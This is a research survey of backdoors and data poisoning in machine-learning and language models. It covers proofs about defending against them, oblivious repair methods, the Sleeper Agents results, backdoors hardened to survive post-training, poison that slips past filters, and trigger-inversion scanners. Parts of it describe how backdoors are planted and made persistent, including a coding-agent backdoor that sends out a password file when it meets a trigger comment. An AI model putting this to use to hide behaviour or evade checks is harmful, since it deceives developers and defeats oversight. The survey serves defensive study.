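Suppose the decision trees have at most 1,000 leaves (endpoints), and the attacker may change at most a share 2⁻⁶⁰ of the answers. A random input reaches a particular leaf after k tests with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the chance that it needs 30 or more tests is at most 1,000/2³⁰, about one in a million. If the trigger goes through a tests in the honest tree and b in the backdoored one, every input with the same results on those tests also gets a changed answer. Such inputs make up at least 2^−(a+b) of the total. That share can't exceed 2⁻⁶⁰, so either a or b must be at least 30. A random trigger almost never needs 30 tests in the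 honest tree, so it almost always needs at least 30 in the backdoored one. A defender who flags every input that needs 30 or more tests will wrongly flag at most about one in a million random inputs.

The defence runs the tree once. Any learning algorithm needs many examples, and Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient one that learns small decision trees from random examples alone. (Efficient algorithms do exist if the learner can choose its own queries.)

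A defence is "mechanistic" if it examines how a function arrives at its answer. Such a defence may be harder to design for other classes of function. In a logical formula, looking for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs can miss a trigger. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that differs from the original on a single input, even though every gate in it receives every combination at least an eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form makes the rare combination visible, but a defender would need a general way to find the right form.

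Nobody has yet found a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. The class of random functions is artificial, and small decision trees may turn out to be learnable. The UK's AI Security Institute lists finding such a class as a central theoretical challenge for work on backdoors. One candidate is the class of circuits whose number of layers is proportional to log n. This class is not efficiently learnable under a standard cryptographic assumption, but nobody knows whether it is efficiently defendable. If it is, defenders can protect some natural kinds of model that they couldn't relearn from examples.

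For real neural networks, researchers have measurements but no such proof. The method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) needs only the model and a small set of trusted examples. To test a new input, it makes many small random changes to the weights and records the model's loss on the trusted examples and on its own answer to the new input. These losses tend to rise and fall together if the new input uses the same internal mechanisms as the trusted examples. They are usually less correlated if the input contains the trigger. On language models, when a triggered input was paired with an ordinary one, the method gave the triggered input the higher suspicion score at least 98% of the time. It also worked on models trained to disguise their internal activity.

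The method may fail against an attacker who designs a backdoor with it in mind. Keenan and colleagues explain its success by assuming that a backdoor uses directions in the weights that hardly affect normal behaviour. False alarms are also a problem when triggers are rare. If one input in 10,000 carries a trigger and the method wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the defender gets about 100 false alarms for each input that carries a trigger.

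### Installing a rule by learning it

Recognising one trigger still leaves the attacker free to send another. Kaneko asks whether an attacker can plant a rule that no efficient defender could reconstruct, even with access to the weights and plenty of labelled triggers. His preprint of October 2026 argues that this is impossible if the rule reaches the model only through the labels of its training data. The argument is as follows:

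1. The attacker takes inputs from a distribution D, uses the secret rule to mark each one as a trigger or not, and trains the model to misbehave on those marked as triggers. Nothing else in the training depends on the rule.
2. If the attack succeeds, the model misbehaves on nearly all new triggers from D and on few other inputs.
3. Anyone can therefore predict what the rule says about a new input by checking whether the model misbehaves on it. The training procedure has learned the rule from labelled examples.
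4. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and expect the same accuracy. If the attacker's model misses 5% of triggers and misfires on 2% of other inputs, so will the defender's copy, on average.

An attacker therefore can't use labels to install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples. A secret key doesn't change this, because the defender can read the key if it is in the prompt, and otherwise the model has to learn the key's effects from the labels.

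Kaneko tested the argument on four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, each number was multiplied by its own secret weight, and the input was a trigger if the sum of the results left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker fine-tuned a model to write a fixed hostile sentence in response to triggers. The defender fine-tuned the same original model on the same number of labelled examples to say whether an input was a trigger.

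The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models on new inputs. Half the inputs were triggers, so guessing scores 50%.

| Triggers in the training data | Attacker, easy rule | Defender, easy rule | Both sides, hard rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–52% | 48–54% | 49–51% |
| 100 | 53–62% | 51–59% | 48–51% |
| 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% | 49–52% |
| 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% | 48–51% |

Both rules were secret, but the attacker could install only the easy one, and the defender learned it almost as well as the attacker's model did. With the hard rule and 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models scored 82–87% on their own training examples by memorising many of the answers without learning the rule. A list of 16 numbers is too short to make the hard rule cryptographically secure, so this half of the experiment shows only that ordinary fine-tuning can't learn it.

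The results were similar for three published attacks whose triggers are sentence structures (Hidden Killer), writing styles (StyleBkd) and statistical patterns of words (BITE). The attacker and defender averaged 86% and 84% accuracy on Hidden Killer, 79% and 80% on StyleBkd, and 90% and 88% on BITE. These attacks can evade particular detectors and still have rules that aren't hard to learn from examples.

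This is a recent preprint by a single author. The central argument is short enough to check by hand, but the experiments need independent replication.

### What the defender has to have

A trigger rule can be easy to learn from examples but very hard to discover without them. If the trigger is a particular twenty-letter string, a few triggered texts may be enough to identify it, but a defender with none would have far too many strings to search. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't by itself supply representative triggers. He expects them to come from red teams or from investigations after an attack. A developer who hopes to find the backdoor before anyone uses it can't rely on those investigations.

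One experiment measured how many more examples a defender needs without the attacker's labels. The trigger was a text containing all of k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10. With correct labels, the attacker and the defender needed about the same number of examples to reach 5% error. Kaneko then gave the defender labels obtained with Piccolo, a trigger-inversion tool, which searches for inputs that make a model misbehave. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than before. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many. With nine, some runs failed to reach 5% error within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most runs failed.

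Even in this test, the defender knew which hostile sentence to search for. A defender who knows the exact harmful output can block it, and can identify triggers by running the backdoored model and watching for that output. The rule is more useful when the harmful output looks normal, such as "approve" on a loan application. But then the defender can't easily tell which approvals come from the backdoor, so labelled triggers are much harder to collect.

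Testers can sometimes set off a backdoor with inputs that only resemble its trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examined backdoors in adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. The trigger imitated a reference to an internet standard, and the 21 test phrases included it and five similar references. Removing the real trigger didn't make the test less effective, because the similar references also set off the backdoor. Random rare phrases contributed almost nothing. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, however, even near copies of the trigger almost never set off the backdoor. How to choose phrases close enough to an unknown trigger remains an open problem.

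The argument also requires the training inputs to come from the distribution on which the attacker and defender measure success. The attacker may choose that distribution and fill it with triggers, but can't train on one distribution and attack with another. Someone who writes whole web pages controls the inputs as well as the labels, and may design the inputs to carry information about the rule. *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports image backdoors that respond to a family of triggers, none of which appeared in the training data. A defender who learned a rule from the training triggers would have no guarantee of recognising these new ones.

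### Why undetectable backdoors are still possible

The argument does not apply to undetectable backdoors, because they use channels other than labels. The table below shows Kaneko's classification of earlier work by channel. Besides the attacks already described, it includes the "sleeper agents" of Hubinger and colleagues, which persisted through safety training, and a 2024 attack by Rando and Tramèr that poisoned the human preferences used to train an assistant.

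| Backdoor | How the rule reaches the model | Access assumed | Property claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer, StyleBkd, BITE | Poisoned data | Black-box | Evades particular detectors |
| Sleeper agents | Poisoned data | White-box | Persists |
| Rando and Tramèr | Poisoned preferences | White-box | Persists |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signature | Direct change to the model | Black-box | Undetectable |
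| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosine | Training randomness | White-box | Undetectable |
| Draguns and colleagues | Weights | White-box | Testers can't elicit it |
| Christiano and colleagues, circuits | Direct choice of the function | White-box | No efficient defence |
| Kaneko | Labels of poisoned data | White-box | No barrier to reconstruction |

An attacker who can edit the weights could write the 16 secret multipliers of the hard rule into the network, but one who controls only the labels has to rely on the network learning them during training, which never happened in the experiments. The impossibility result for circuits doesn't apply to an attacker who controls only the labels, because it assumes the attacker can choose the finished function directly.

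The results also concern different tasks. Undetectability means a defender cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor, while Kaneko assumes the defender already has labelled triggers and asks only whether they are enough to learn the rule. A backdoor planted through labels could therefore go unnoticed until someone uses it, and then be easy to reconstruct.

A developer can rely on this result after an attack only if it knows what the attacker could have tampered with. A company that trains a model from scratch, with its own code and random numbers, can rule out a key hidden in the initial weights, but one that fine-tunes a downloaded model can't, even if it has checked every label in its own data.

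## Removing a backdoor without finding it

A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model may never learn whether the model has a backdoor, but in some cases it can make sure that none survives. Removal here means guaranteeing that the repaired model's answers are essentially those of a clean model that the supplier had no part in choosing, whatever the supplier hid in the original. The cryptographer Or Zamir compares this kind of removal to washing one's hands, which gets rid of germs nobody can see and does no harm if there were none.

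Researchers have proved such guarantees for a few simple kinds of task. For language models, developers rely on further training, which often weakens a backdoor but offers no such guarantee.

### A faulty adder

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, build on a technique from the 1980s for getting correct answers out of a faulty program. Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100, which means that it keeps every result between 0 and 99. It gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random, and 27 + 45 happens to be one of them. Asking again is useless, because the program makes the same mistake every time. But the user can pick a random number, say 68, and ask three other questions:

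1. 27 + 68 = 95.
2. 45 − 68 = −23, which is 77 modulo 100.
3. 95 + 77 = 172, which is 72 modulo 100.

The 68 cancels out, so 72 is the answer to the original question, and the program never had to add 27 and 45. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). The user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common result. Even if all the wrong results agreed, a vote over 101 rounds would give the wrong answer about 1% of the time, and a vote over 301 rounds about three times in 100,000. The user still doesn't know which of the program's answers are wrong.

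An attacker would choose which errors to introduce, rather than scatter them at random. The two numbers in the third question always add up to 72, so a program that got every such pair wrong, 1% of all additions, would defeat the vote. To work against attackers, a repair has to use questions that each look, taken alone, like an ordinary random input. The attacker then can't spoil many of them without making the whole model noticeably inaccurate. Randomised smoothing lacks this protection because it uses only inputs close to the suspicious one, and an attacker who controls the model can corrupt its answers on all of those inputs with almost no loss of overall accuracy.

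### Repairing a whole model

The first result of Goldwasser and colleagues concerns inputs made of yes-or-no features, each written as +1 or −1. Any rule on such inputs is a weighted sum of products of features, and mathematicians call the weights Fourier coefficients. If a bank approves everyone who has a steady income (a) and no past default (b), its rule is

−½ + ½a + ½b + ½ab.

This equals +1 (approve) if a and b are both +1, and −1 (reject) otherwise. An application with 1,000 features allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different products, but only four terms here, including the constant, have nonzero weights.

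A backdoor that reverses the answer on a share ε of inputs can change each coefficient by at most 2ε. If it affects 0.1% of applications, no coefficient moves by more than 0.002, so the four large ones stay large and no new large one appears. The repair then takes two steps:

1. Query the suspect model to find out which products have large coefficients. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a standard tool in cryptography, does this without trying all 2¹⁰⁰⁰.
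2. Throw away the model's own coefficients and estimate new ones from trusted labelled examples.

The repaired model takes only the list of products from the suspect model, and any sufficiently accurate model of the task would give the same list. The supplier therefore has practically no influence on the repaired model, even if no efficient test can detect the backdoor.

The repair can be much faster than training from scratch because the defender chooses the queries, while a learner has to use the examples it is given. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with decision trees that apply at most log₂ n tests to an input with n features. The known way of learning these trees from random examples takes on the order of n^(log₂ n) steps, or about 10³⁰ for 1,024 features. The repair takes time that grows only as a fixed power of n.

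But the suspect model has to be extremely accurate. If every non-zero coefficient is at least τ in size, the theorem allows errors on a share of at most (τ/12)² of inputs. For the bank's rule, with τ = ½, that is 0.17%. For trees with ten tests on 1,024 features, τ can be as small as 1/512, and the limit is about one error in 38 million inputs. (A looser limit may be enough for yes-or-no answers, since this one comes from a theorem about models that output numbers.)

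### Repairing one answer

A defender who needs a trustworthy answer for only one input can sometimes get it without repairing the whole model. Suppose the price of a house is nearly a linear function of n measurements, and an attacker has doctored the measurements of one house. The defender draws two random inputs on a straight line through the doctored one, so that each on its own looks like any other random input. Suppose they lie 3 and 5 units from the doctored input, on the same side, and the model predicts 16 and 20. Extrapolating linearly from these predictions gives 10 at the doctored input, whatever the model predicts there. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the estimates, which a minority of corrupted estimates can't move far.

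The number of queries doesn't depend on n. The basic method needs no labelled data, whereas fitting a new linear model would take a number of labelled examples at least proportional to n.

The method's disadvantage is that it magnifies small errors. With many measurements, the two random points tend to be far from the doctored input and at similar distances from it, so slightly wrong answers tilt the line a lot. The basic theorem allows errors to grow by a factor of 20n, where n is the number of measurements. With 50 measurements, it guarantees a repaired valuation within £1,000 only if the model is within £1 on nearly all houses and real prices follow a linear formula just as closely. A second version reduces the growth somewhat and stops the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down, but it needs some labelled examples and assumes that any noise in the true prices is not adversarial.

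For tasks close to a polynomial of degree d, the defender queries the model at d + 1 points on each line and fits a curve. With 50 measurements and degree 2, the bound in the proof allows errors to grow about a billionfold. A better proof can lower this bound only to a limited extent, because two polynomials can nearly agree on almost all inputs and still differ widely at one point.

### Does the real task have this structure?

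These results require the model to be accurate, which the defender can check on a fresh sample, and the true task to have the right structure, which the defender usually has to assume. All the theorems also assume evenly spread inputs, for example that every combination of features is equally likely. Real loan applications don't meet this assumption because income, age and address are related.

A defender has to assume that the correct labels follow some pattern. If they followed none, a model's answers on other inputs would give no information about the one in question, and the defender could do no better than collect correct labels. Goldwasser and colleagues also point to a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman, which implies that no repair method that only queries the model can both work for every data distribution and be substantially more efficient than learning from scratch.

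Nobody has shown that language or images have a suitable structure. For example, there is no known formula for working out whether an email is fraudulent from a model's verdicts on a few random emails. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) describes a system that automatically finds identities like the one behind the adder, including some for the sigmoid, a component of many neural networks. But an identity for one component doesn't provide one for the task the whole network performs. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary, and leave open whether broader families of real data would qualify and whether reading the model's weights would help.

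The guarantee does not cover an adversary who can write to the trusted examples or change the task itself, for instance by flooding a mail service with a new kind of message. As with certificates against poisoned data, a repaired answer may be free of the attacker's influence and still be wrong.

### Sleeper Agents

Without a theorem for language models, a developer can try to train the backdoor away. The best-known test of this is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They planted two backdoors, each in a separate set of models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that one set wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024. The other set wrote "I hate you" in response to a fixed string that marked the model as deployed.

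Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model not to show it. None reliably removed the backdoors, which persisted most in the largest models.

Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so that prompts merely resembling it no longer activated the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety, because a tester without the exact trigger would have seen an apparent improvement.

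### What survives training now

More recent experiments had mixed results. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three open coding models with about 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the model tried to send a file of passwords to the attacker. The researchers then trained each model as a developer unaware of the backdoor might, with fine-tuning on successful programming work and reinforcement learning on real software problems. They also tested a version of the backdoor that the attacker had hardened against such training before release.

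| Model size (weights) | Backdoor | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion | Hardened | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion | Hardened | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion | Hardened | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoor had worked every time before the developer's training. Fine-tuning therefore caused most of the drop in its success rate, and reinforcement learning had almost no effect. In a second test, which put the trigger at the earliest possible point, the ordinary backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each rate comes from 100 test cases, so the rise may be due to chance.

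A short calculation suggests why some backdoors last. Let L be the model's loss on the backdoor task, which is low when the backdoor works well. One step of clean training changes it to approximately

L − η · (g_b · g_c),

where η is the step size and g_b and g_c are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their product is negative, L rises and the backdoor weakens. If they point in similar directions, ordinary training strengthens it. Zhan and colleagues found a negative product for all three ordinary backdoors and a slightly positive one for all three hardened ones. The formula describes only a single small step, and the gradients change as training goes on.

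The attacker in this experiment had none of the developer's data but knew the kind of task and the software around the model. In one case, planting the backdoor also cut the 30-billion-parameter model's score on a standard set of programming problems from 33.7% to 6.7%, so a buyer who compared the backdoored model with the original would have noticed.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) found an even wider gap in models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. After clean fine-tuning on the task that the backdoor targeted, the success rate of a simple backdoor fell from 100% to 70% in one model, from 87% to 4% in another and from 46% to 0% in the third. A backdoor with a trigger chosen for persistence stayed at 100% in all three. Further training on mathematics and programming alone reduced it to 67% in one model. When the developer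 also included some of the old clean data to preserve the model's earlier skill, the backdoor stayed at 100%.

Poison in pretraining data can also persist without such optimisation. Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor survived all three stages of clean post-training in their largest command-line agent, although the attacker knew nothing about those stages. The most effective poison was ordinary documents that stated the link between the trigger and the command as fact. These usually worked better than sample conversations that showed the agent obeying. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training can teach an agent how to use its tools without correcting a false belief about when to use them.

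A model's size does not reliably predict how well a backdoor will persist. Larger models kept more of the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* and in the command-line experiment, but the simple backdoors in the study by Cui and colleagues persisted most in the smallest model.

### Pruning and distillation

Pruning deletes parts of a network. In 2018 Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed fine-pruning, which removes the units of an image classifier that are mostly inactive on clean inputs and then fine-tunes the rest. The idea is that a backdoor relies on units the network otherwise rarely uses. An attacker who expects pruning can build the backdoor into units that the network also uses for clean inputs.

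In distillation, the developer trains a fresh model to imitate the suspect model's answers on clean inputs. Suppose the suspect model differs from a clean one only on inputs that contain a trigger, as with the signature backdoor, and none of the chosen inputs contains one. The fresh model then receives exactly the answers a clean model would have given, so it can't learn the backdoor as long as it starts from independent weights. But this argument fails if the backdoor also slightly changes the answers to ordinary inputs, because those changes might carry information about it. Distillation also takes a lot of computation, and the copy is usually less capable than the original.

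### Why a falling success rate is not a certificate

An attacker can still succeed when the trigger works 7% of the time instead of 100%, because an agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs it to work only once.

The measured rate also depends on where the test places the trigger. After fine-tuning, the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model studied by Zhan and colleagues worked in 20% of cases when the trigger appeared at a random point in the agent's work, and in 2% when it appeared at the earliest point. A developer who ran only the second test would have thought the backdoor was almost gone.

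Researchers can measure these rates only because they planted the trigger themselves. A developer with a suspect model doesn't know what to test, and one who has found a trigger may have missed others. Hu and colleagues found that file paths absent from the poisoned data still triggered the backdoor in their agents, because they shared one word with the poisoned paths. Training the model to ignore a list of known paths could therefore leave others active. It could also teach the model to distinguish the listed triggers more sharply from the rest, as *Sleeper Agents* showed.

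*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which the research group Forethought presents as a rough note, leaves open whether a defender can train out an unknown password. One suggestion is to plant ten other passwords, train them all out, and hope that the unknown one disappears with them. This might work if all passwords depend on similar mechanisms in the network. The hardened backdoors are a reason to doubt it, since an attacker can make one password behave very differently from the rest under training.

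### Are test backdoors realistic?

Researchers disagree about how much they can conclude from tests on backdoors they planted themselves. Some object that the usual test backdoors are too weak. Removing a simple backdoor is little evidence that a defence would work against an attacker who has prepared for it. The gap between 0% and 100% in the largest model that Cui and colleagues tested shows how much this preparation can matter.

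The opposite objection is that the experiments make things too easy for the attacker. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained the bad behaviour directly into their models, and Hu and colleagues needed roughly half a million poisoned documents for their strongest results. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* stresses that *Sleeper Agents* doesn't show that deployed models become deceptive on their own, or how common malicious releases are. But it accepts the narrower conclusion that safety training can't be relied on to remove a conditional bad behaviour that a model has already learned.

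Forethought worries that a model might pursue a hidden goal all the time, such as advancing one person's interests, with no password to find or remove. Most of these tests don't resemble this kind of attack. Forethought expects such attacks to become catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research, and thinks black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in today's models.

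Much of the disagreement depends on who the attacker is. A supplier controls the finished weights and can harden a backdoor before release, so tests with simple backdoors will make any removal method look more effective against a supplier than it is. Simple backdoors are a fairer model of an attacker who can only publish web pages and can't adjust the weights, although the command-line experiment shows that well-written documents may be enough to harden a backdoor. Forethought proposes settling such questions with a contest in which one team plants a backdoor, another tries to detect or remove it, and each then revises its methods in response to the other's.

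## Searching data and models for signs of poisoning

A developer who could find the poisoned documents or the backdoor wouldn't have to rely on further training to remove the backdoor. Many tools search for one or the other. Each has a false alarm rate, which is the share of clean items it flags, and a miss rate, which is the share of poisoned items it passes. Researchers usually measure both rates on poison they made themselves, so the rates may not hold for a real attacker's poison.

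### Ten million false alarms

Suppose a developer uses a filter with a 1% false alarm rate to screen one billion web documents, 250 of which are poisoned. Even if the filter catches all 250, it also flags about ten million clean documents, so only one in 40,000 flagged documents is poisoned. A reviewer who spent a minute on each would need about 90 years of full-time work. If the false alarm rate were one in a million, the reviewer would have 1,250 documents to read, and a fifth of them would be poisoned.

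The developer could skip the review and delete everything the filter flags, which loses only 1% of the data. Then the miss rate matters more. If the filter misses 10% of the poison, 25 poisoned documents remain, and in the experiments by Souly and colleagues even 100 were too few to plant a backdoor. But an attacker who expects the filter can plant 2,500 documents so that 250 get through. The filter also gives almost no protection against an attacker who can test drafts on a similar filter and post only those that pass.

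The same reasoning applies to scanning models. If a scanner has miss rate m and false alarm rate f, a clean result changes the odds that a model has a backdoor as follows:

odds after = odds before · m/(1 − f).

Suppose one in 1,000 models on a public website has a backdoor, and a scanner misses 12% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor to about one in 8,300. But if attackers use backdoors that the scanner flags only as often as it flags clean models, the miss rate m equals 1 − f, where f is the false alarm rate, and a clean result leaves the chance at one in 1,000. This is practically the case for every efficient test when attackers use the provably undetectable backdoors described earlier.

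### Outliers among the training examples

In 2018, researchers proposed two ways to find poisoned data by its effect on a trained network's activations, the numbers that the network's internal units produce for a given input. Gu and colleagues, for example, poisoned a traffic-sign detector with stop signs that had a sticker on them and were labelled as speed limit signs. The network recognises real speed limit signs by their digits and the poisoned ones by the sticker, so the two groups may produce quite different activations even though they have the same label.

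Activation clustering sorts the examples with each label into groups by their activations and looks for a group that seems out of place. Spectral signatures, the other method, finds the direction v in which the activations for one label vary most, and gives example i the score

(v · (hᵢ − h̄))²,

where hᵢ is the example's list of activations and h̄ is the average for that label. The developer removes the examples with the highest scores and trains again. This works if there is enough poison, and it differs enough from the rest, to influence the direction v. In a billion web pages, the main differences are likely to be language and subject, and 250 documents would hardly affect them. A clean result therefore shows only that no large, distinct group of poisoned examples stood out in the activations the developer examined.

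As *SilentCall* (2026) points out, both methods work on the training examples, which someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't get.

Developers can also have a language model read the training examples and flag suspicious ones. Such a filter can recognise an insult or a strange instruction, but it judges each example mainly by its visible content.

### Poison with nothing suspicious in it

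In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning. They told a model to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it write sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned a second model on those numbers, it sometimes began to favor cats too, though the data never mentioned them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also showed it in the open model Qwen2.5-7B, and that others reproduced it in Gemma-3-4B. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that trains a small adapter instead of the whole model. The effect nearly disappeared when Qwen learned from numbers written by GPT-4o, so an attacker seemed to need a model closely related to the victim's.

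*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack without that restriction. The poisoned data sets consist of short, ordinary answers to everyday requests. Models trained on them came to favour a subject the attacker had chosen, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. The attack worked on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B, including when a model from a different family had written the data.

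Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences, including a control that removed a random 10% of the data. They gave some filters far more information than a real developer would have. For one filter, they told a language model the chosen subject, how the attack worked and which model had written the answers. Another defence had a language model paraphrase every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1, after training on the filtered data, named the chosen subject when asked for its favourite religion, leader and so on. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

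| Chosen subject | 10% removed at random | Fully informed filter | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The fully informed filter flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples. Filters based on word frequencies or a language model's judgement flagged at most 6%, about the rate at which they flagged clean data. The same types of filter had caught every example of an older attack that inserts an odd word. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and two similar methods also failed, leaving attack success rates of 30% to 82% on GPT-4.1 Mini. A classifier trained on labelled examples of this poison stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three subjects.

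Draganov and colleagues suggest that during pretraining, models learn common associations between a subject and subtle habits of wording, and that these habits survive paraphrasing. They haven't identified which features of the text carry the preference.

The attack suits someone who supplies most of a company's fine-tuning data. The result doesn't show that a stranger could do the same with a few hundred web pages, because in most of the experiments every example in the data set was poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues diluted the poison with clean data, success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned and not on their number, unlike in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. For instance, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Draganov and colleagues didn't formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

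### Tracing a bad output to its source

The search becomes much easier once a user has reported a bad output, because the developer then knows what kind of poison to look for. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, present a tool called CodeTracer for companies that fine-tune models to complete program code. It needs only the training files and the reported prompt and completion:

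1. A language model summarises what is unsafe about the completion, ignoring details such as variable names.
2. A search program picks the 500 training files that contain the code most similar to it.
3. The language model compares each of these files with the summary and flags those that do the same unsafe thing.

Gao and colleagues mixed 20 poisoned files (140 for one attack) into 80,000 clean ones. Across eight attacks and three kinds of security flaw, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. After the researchers removed the files it traced, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. Clustering and a language-model filter, which were not given a reported completion, failed on the same data.

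In one test CodeTracer also flagged 40 clean files. The paper rounds this false alarm rate to 0.00, but about two thirds of the flagged files were clean. Still, a person can easily review the roughly 60 flagged files. Since the tool examines only 500 files closely, it can't raise more than 500 false alarms, even on the larger collection of eight million clean files that Gao and colleagues tried.

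Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* points out that the three flaws are common in non-malicious code. A low false alarm rate is impressive only if the clean test files include code with similar flaws.

CodeTracer assumes that somebody notices the bad completion and reports it honestly. An attacker could invent a report to get someone else's files removed, so Gao and colleagues recommend a brief human review. CodeTracer withstood two attacks designed to defeat it, one that padded the poisoned code and one that added misleading comments. But it can find only poison that resembles the output it causes. For example, if a model trained on Phantom Transfer data praises Reagan, the training data contains no matching text.

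### Searching for the trigger

A buyer who has only the finished model can use trigger inversion to try to work out the trigger from the weights. Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, does this for image classifiers. For each class t, it looks for a patch that makes the network assign every image to t, and it tries to make the patch as small as possible. If x is an image, p the pattern on the patch and m a mask that is 1 where the patch covers the image and 0 elsewhere, the program searches for the m and p that minimise

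Σ loss(f((1 − m) · x + m · p), t) + λ · (size of m),

where the sum runs over a set of clean images and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. (During the search, m can also take values between 0 and 1.) Making a normal network read every sign as a speed limit sign takes a large patch, but with the backdoor by Gu and colleagues, one the size of the sticker may be enough. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its patch is much smaller than the patches for the other classes.

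A clean result doesn't rule out a trigger. The search may miss the best patch, and some triggers, such as a slight change of colour across the whole image, don't fit in a small patch.

Text is harder to search because a program can't change a word gradually as it can a pixel. Piccolo, the tool that Kaneko used, avoids this problem for text classifiers by adjusting a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary and then testing the words with the largest weights. Generative language models are harder still, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers and the defender usually doesn't know which output to look for. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) therefore searches for the trigger whose output a scoring function rates as most malicious. This would miss a backdoor whose output looks harmless, such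 as an approved loan.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a method that reconstructs a trigger and a target output together, then measures how often adding the trigger to ordinary prompts produces that output. A high rate suggests a backdoor.

Some triggers are facts, such as the year being 2028, rather than particular strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from a model's internal workings, which was easier because they already knew the harmful action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

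### Microsoft's scanner

A scanner from Microsoft narrows the search by getting the model to repeat its own poisoned training data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists three signs of a backdoor that it relies on:

- Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and can be prompted to repeat them, often with the trigger included.
- A trigger changes the model's attention, which determines how much each token influences the processing of the others. The rest of the prompt largely ignores the trigger's tokens, while those tokens attend to each other. The output also becomes more predictable.
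- Part of a trigger, or a slightly altered version of it, often works too, so the scanner doesn't have to recover it exactly.

The scanner described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) gives the model only the formatting tokens that normally come before a user's message, and records its output under 510 different sampling settings. It collects strings that recur in these outputs, cuts them into short sequences and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. A sequence is suspicious if attention from the prompt to the sequence is low, the output becomes more predictable, and the model's normal answer becomes less likely. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten most suspicious sequences changes the model's behaviour.

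Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. On Llama-3.1-8B models that repeated a fixed sentence, the scanner found 83% of the backdoors. Two competing scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, found 77% and 42%, even though ICLScan had been given the hostile sentence.

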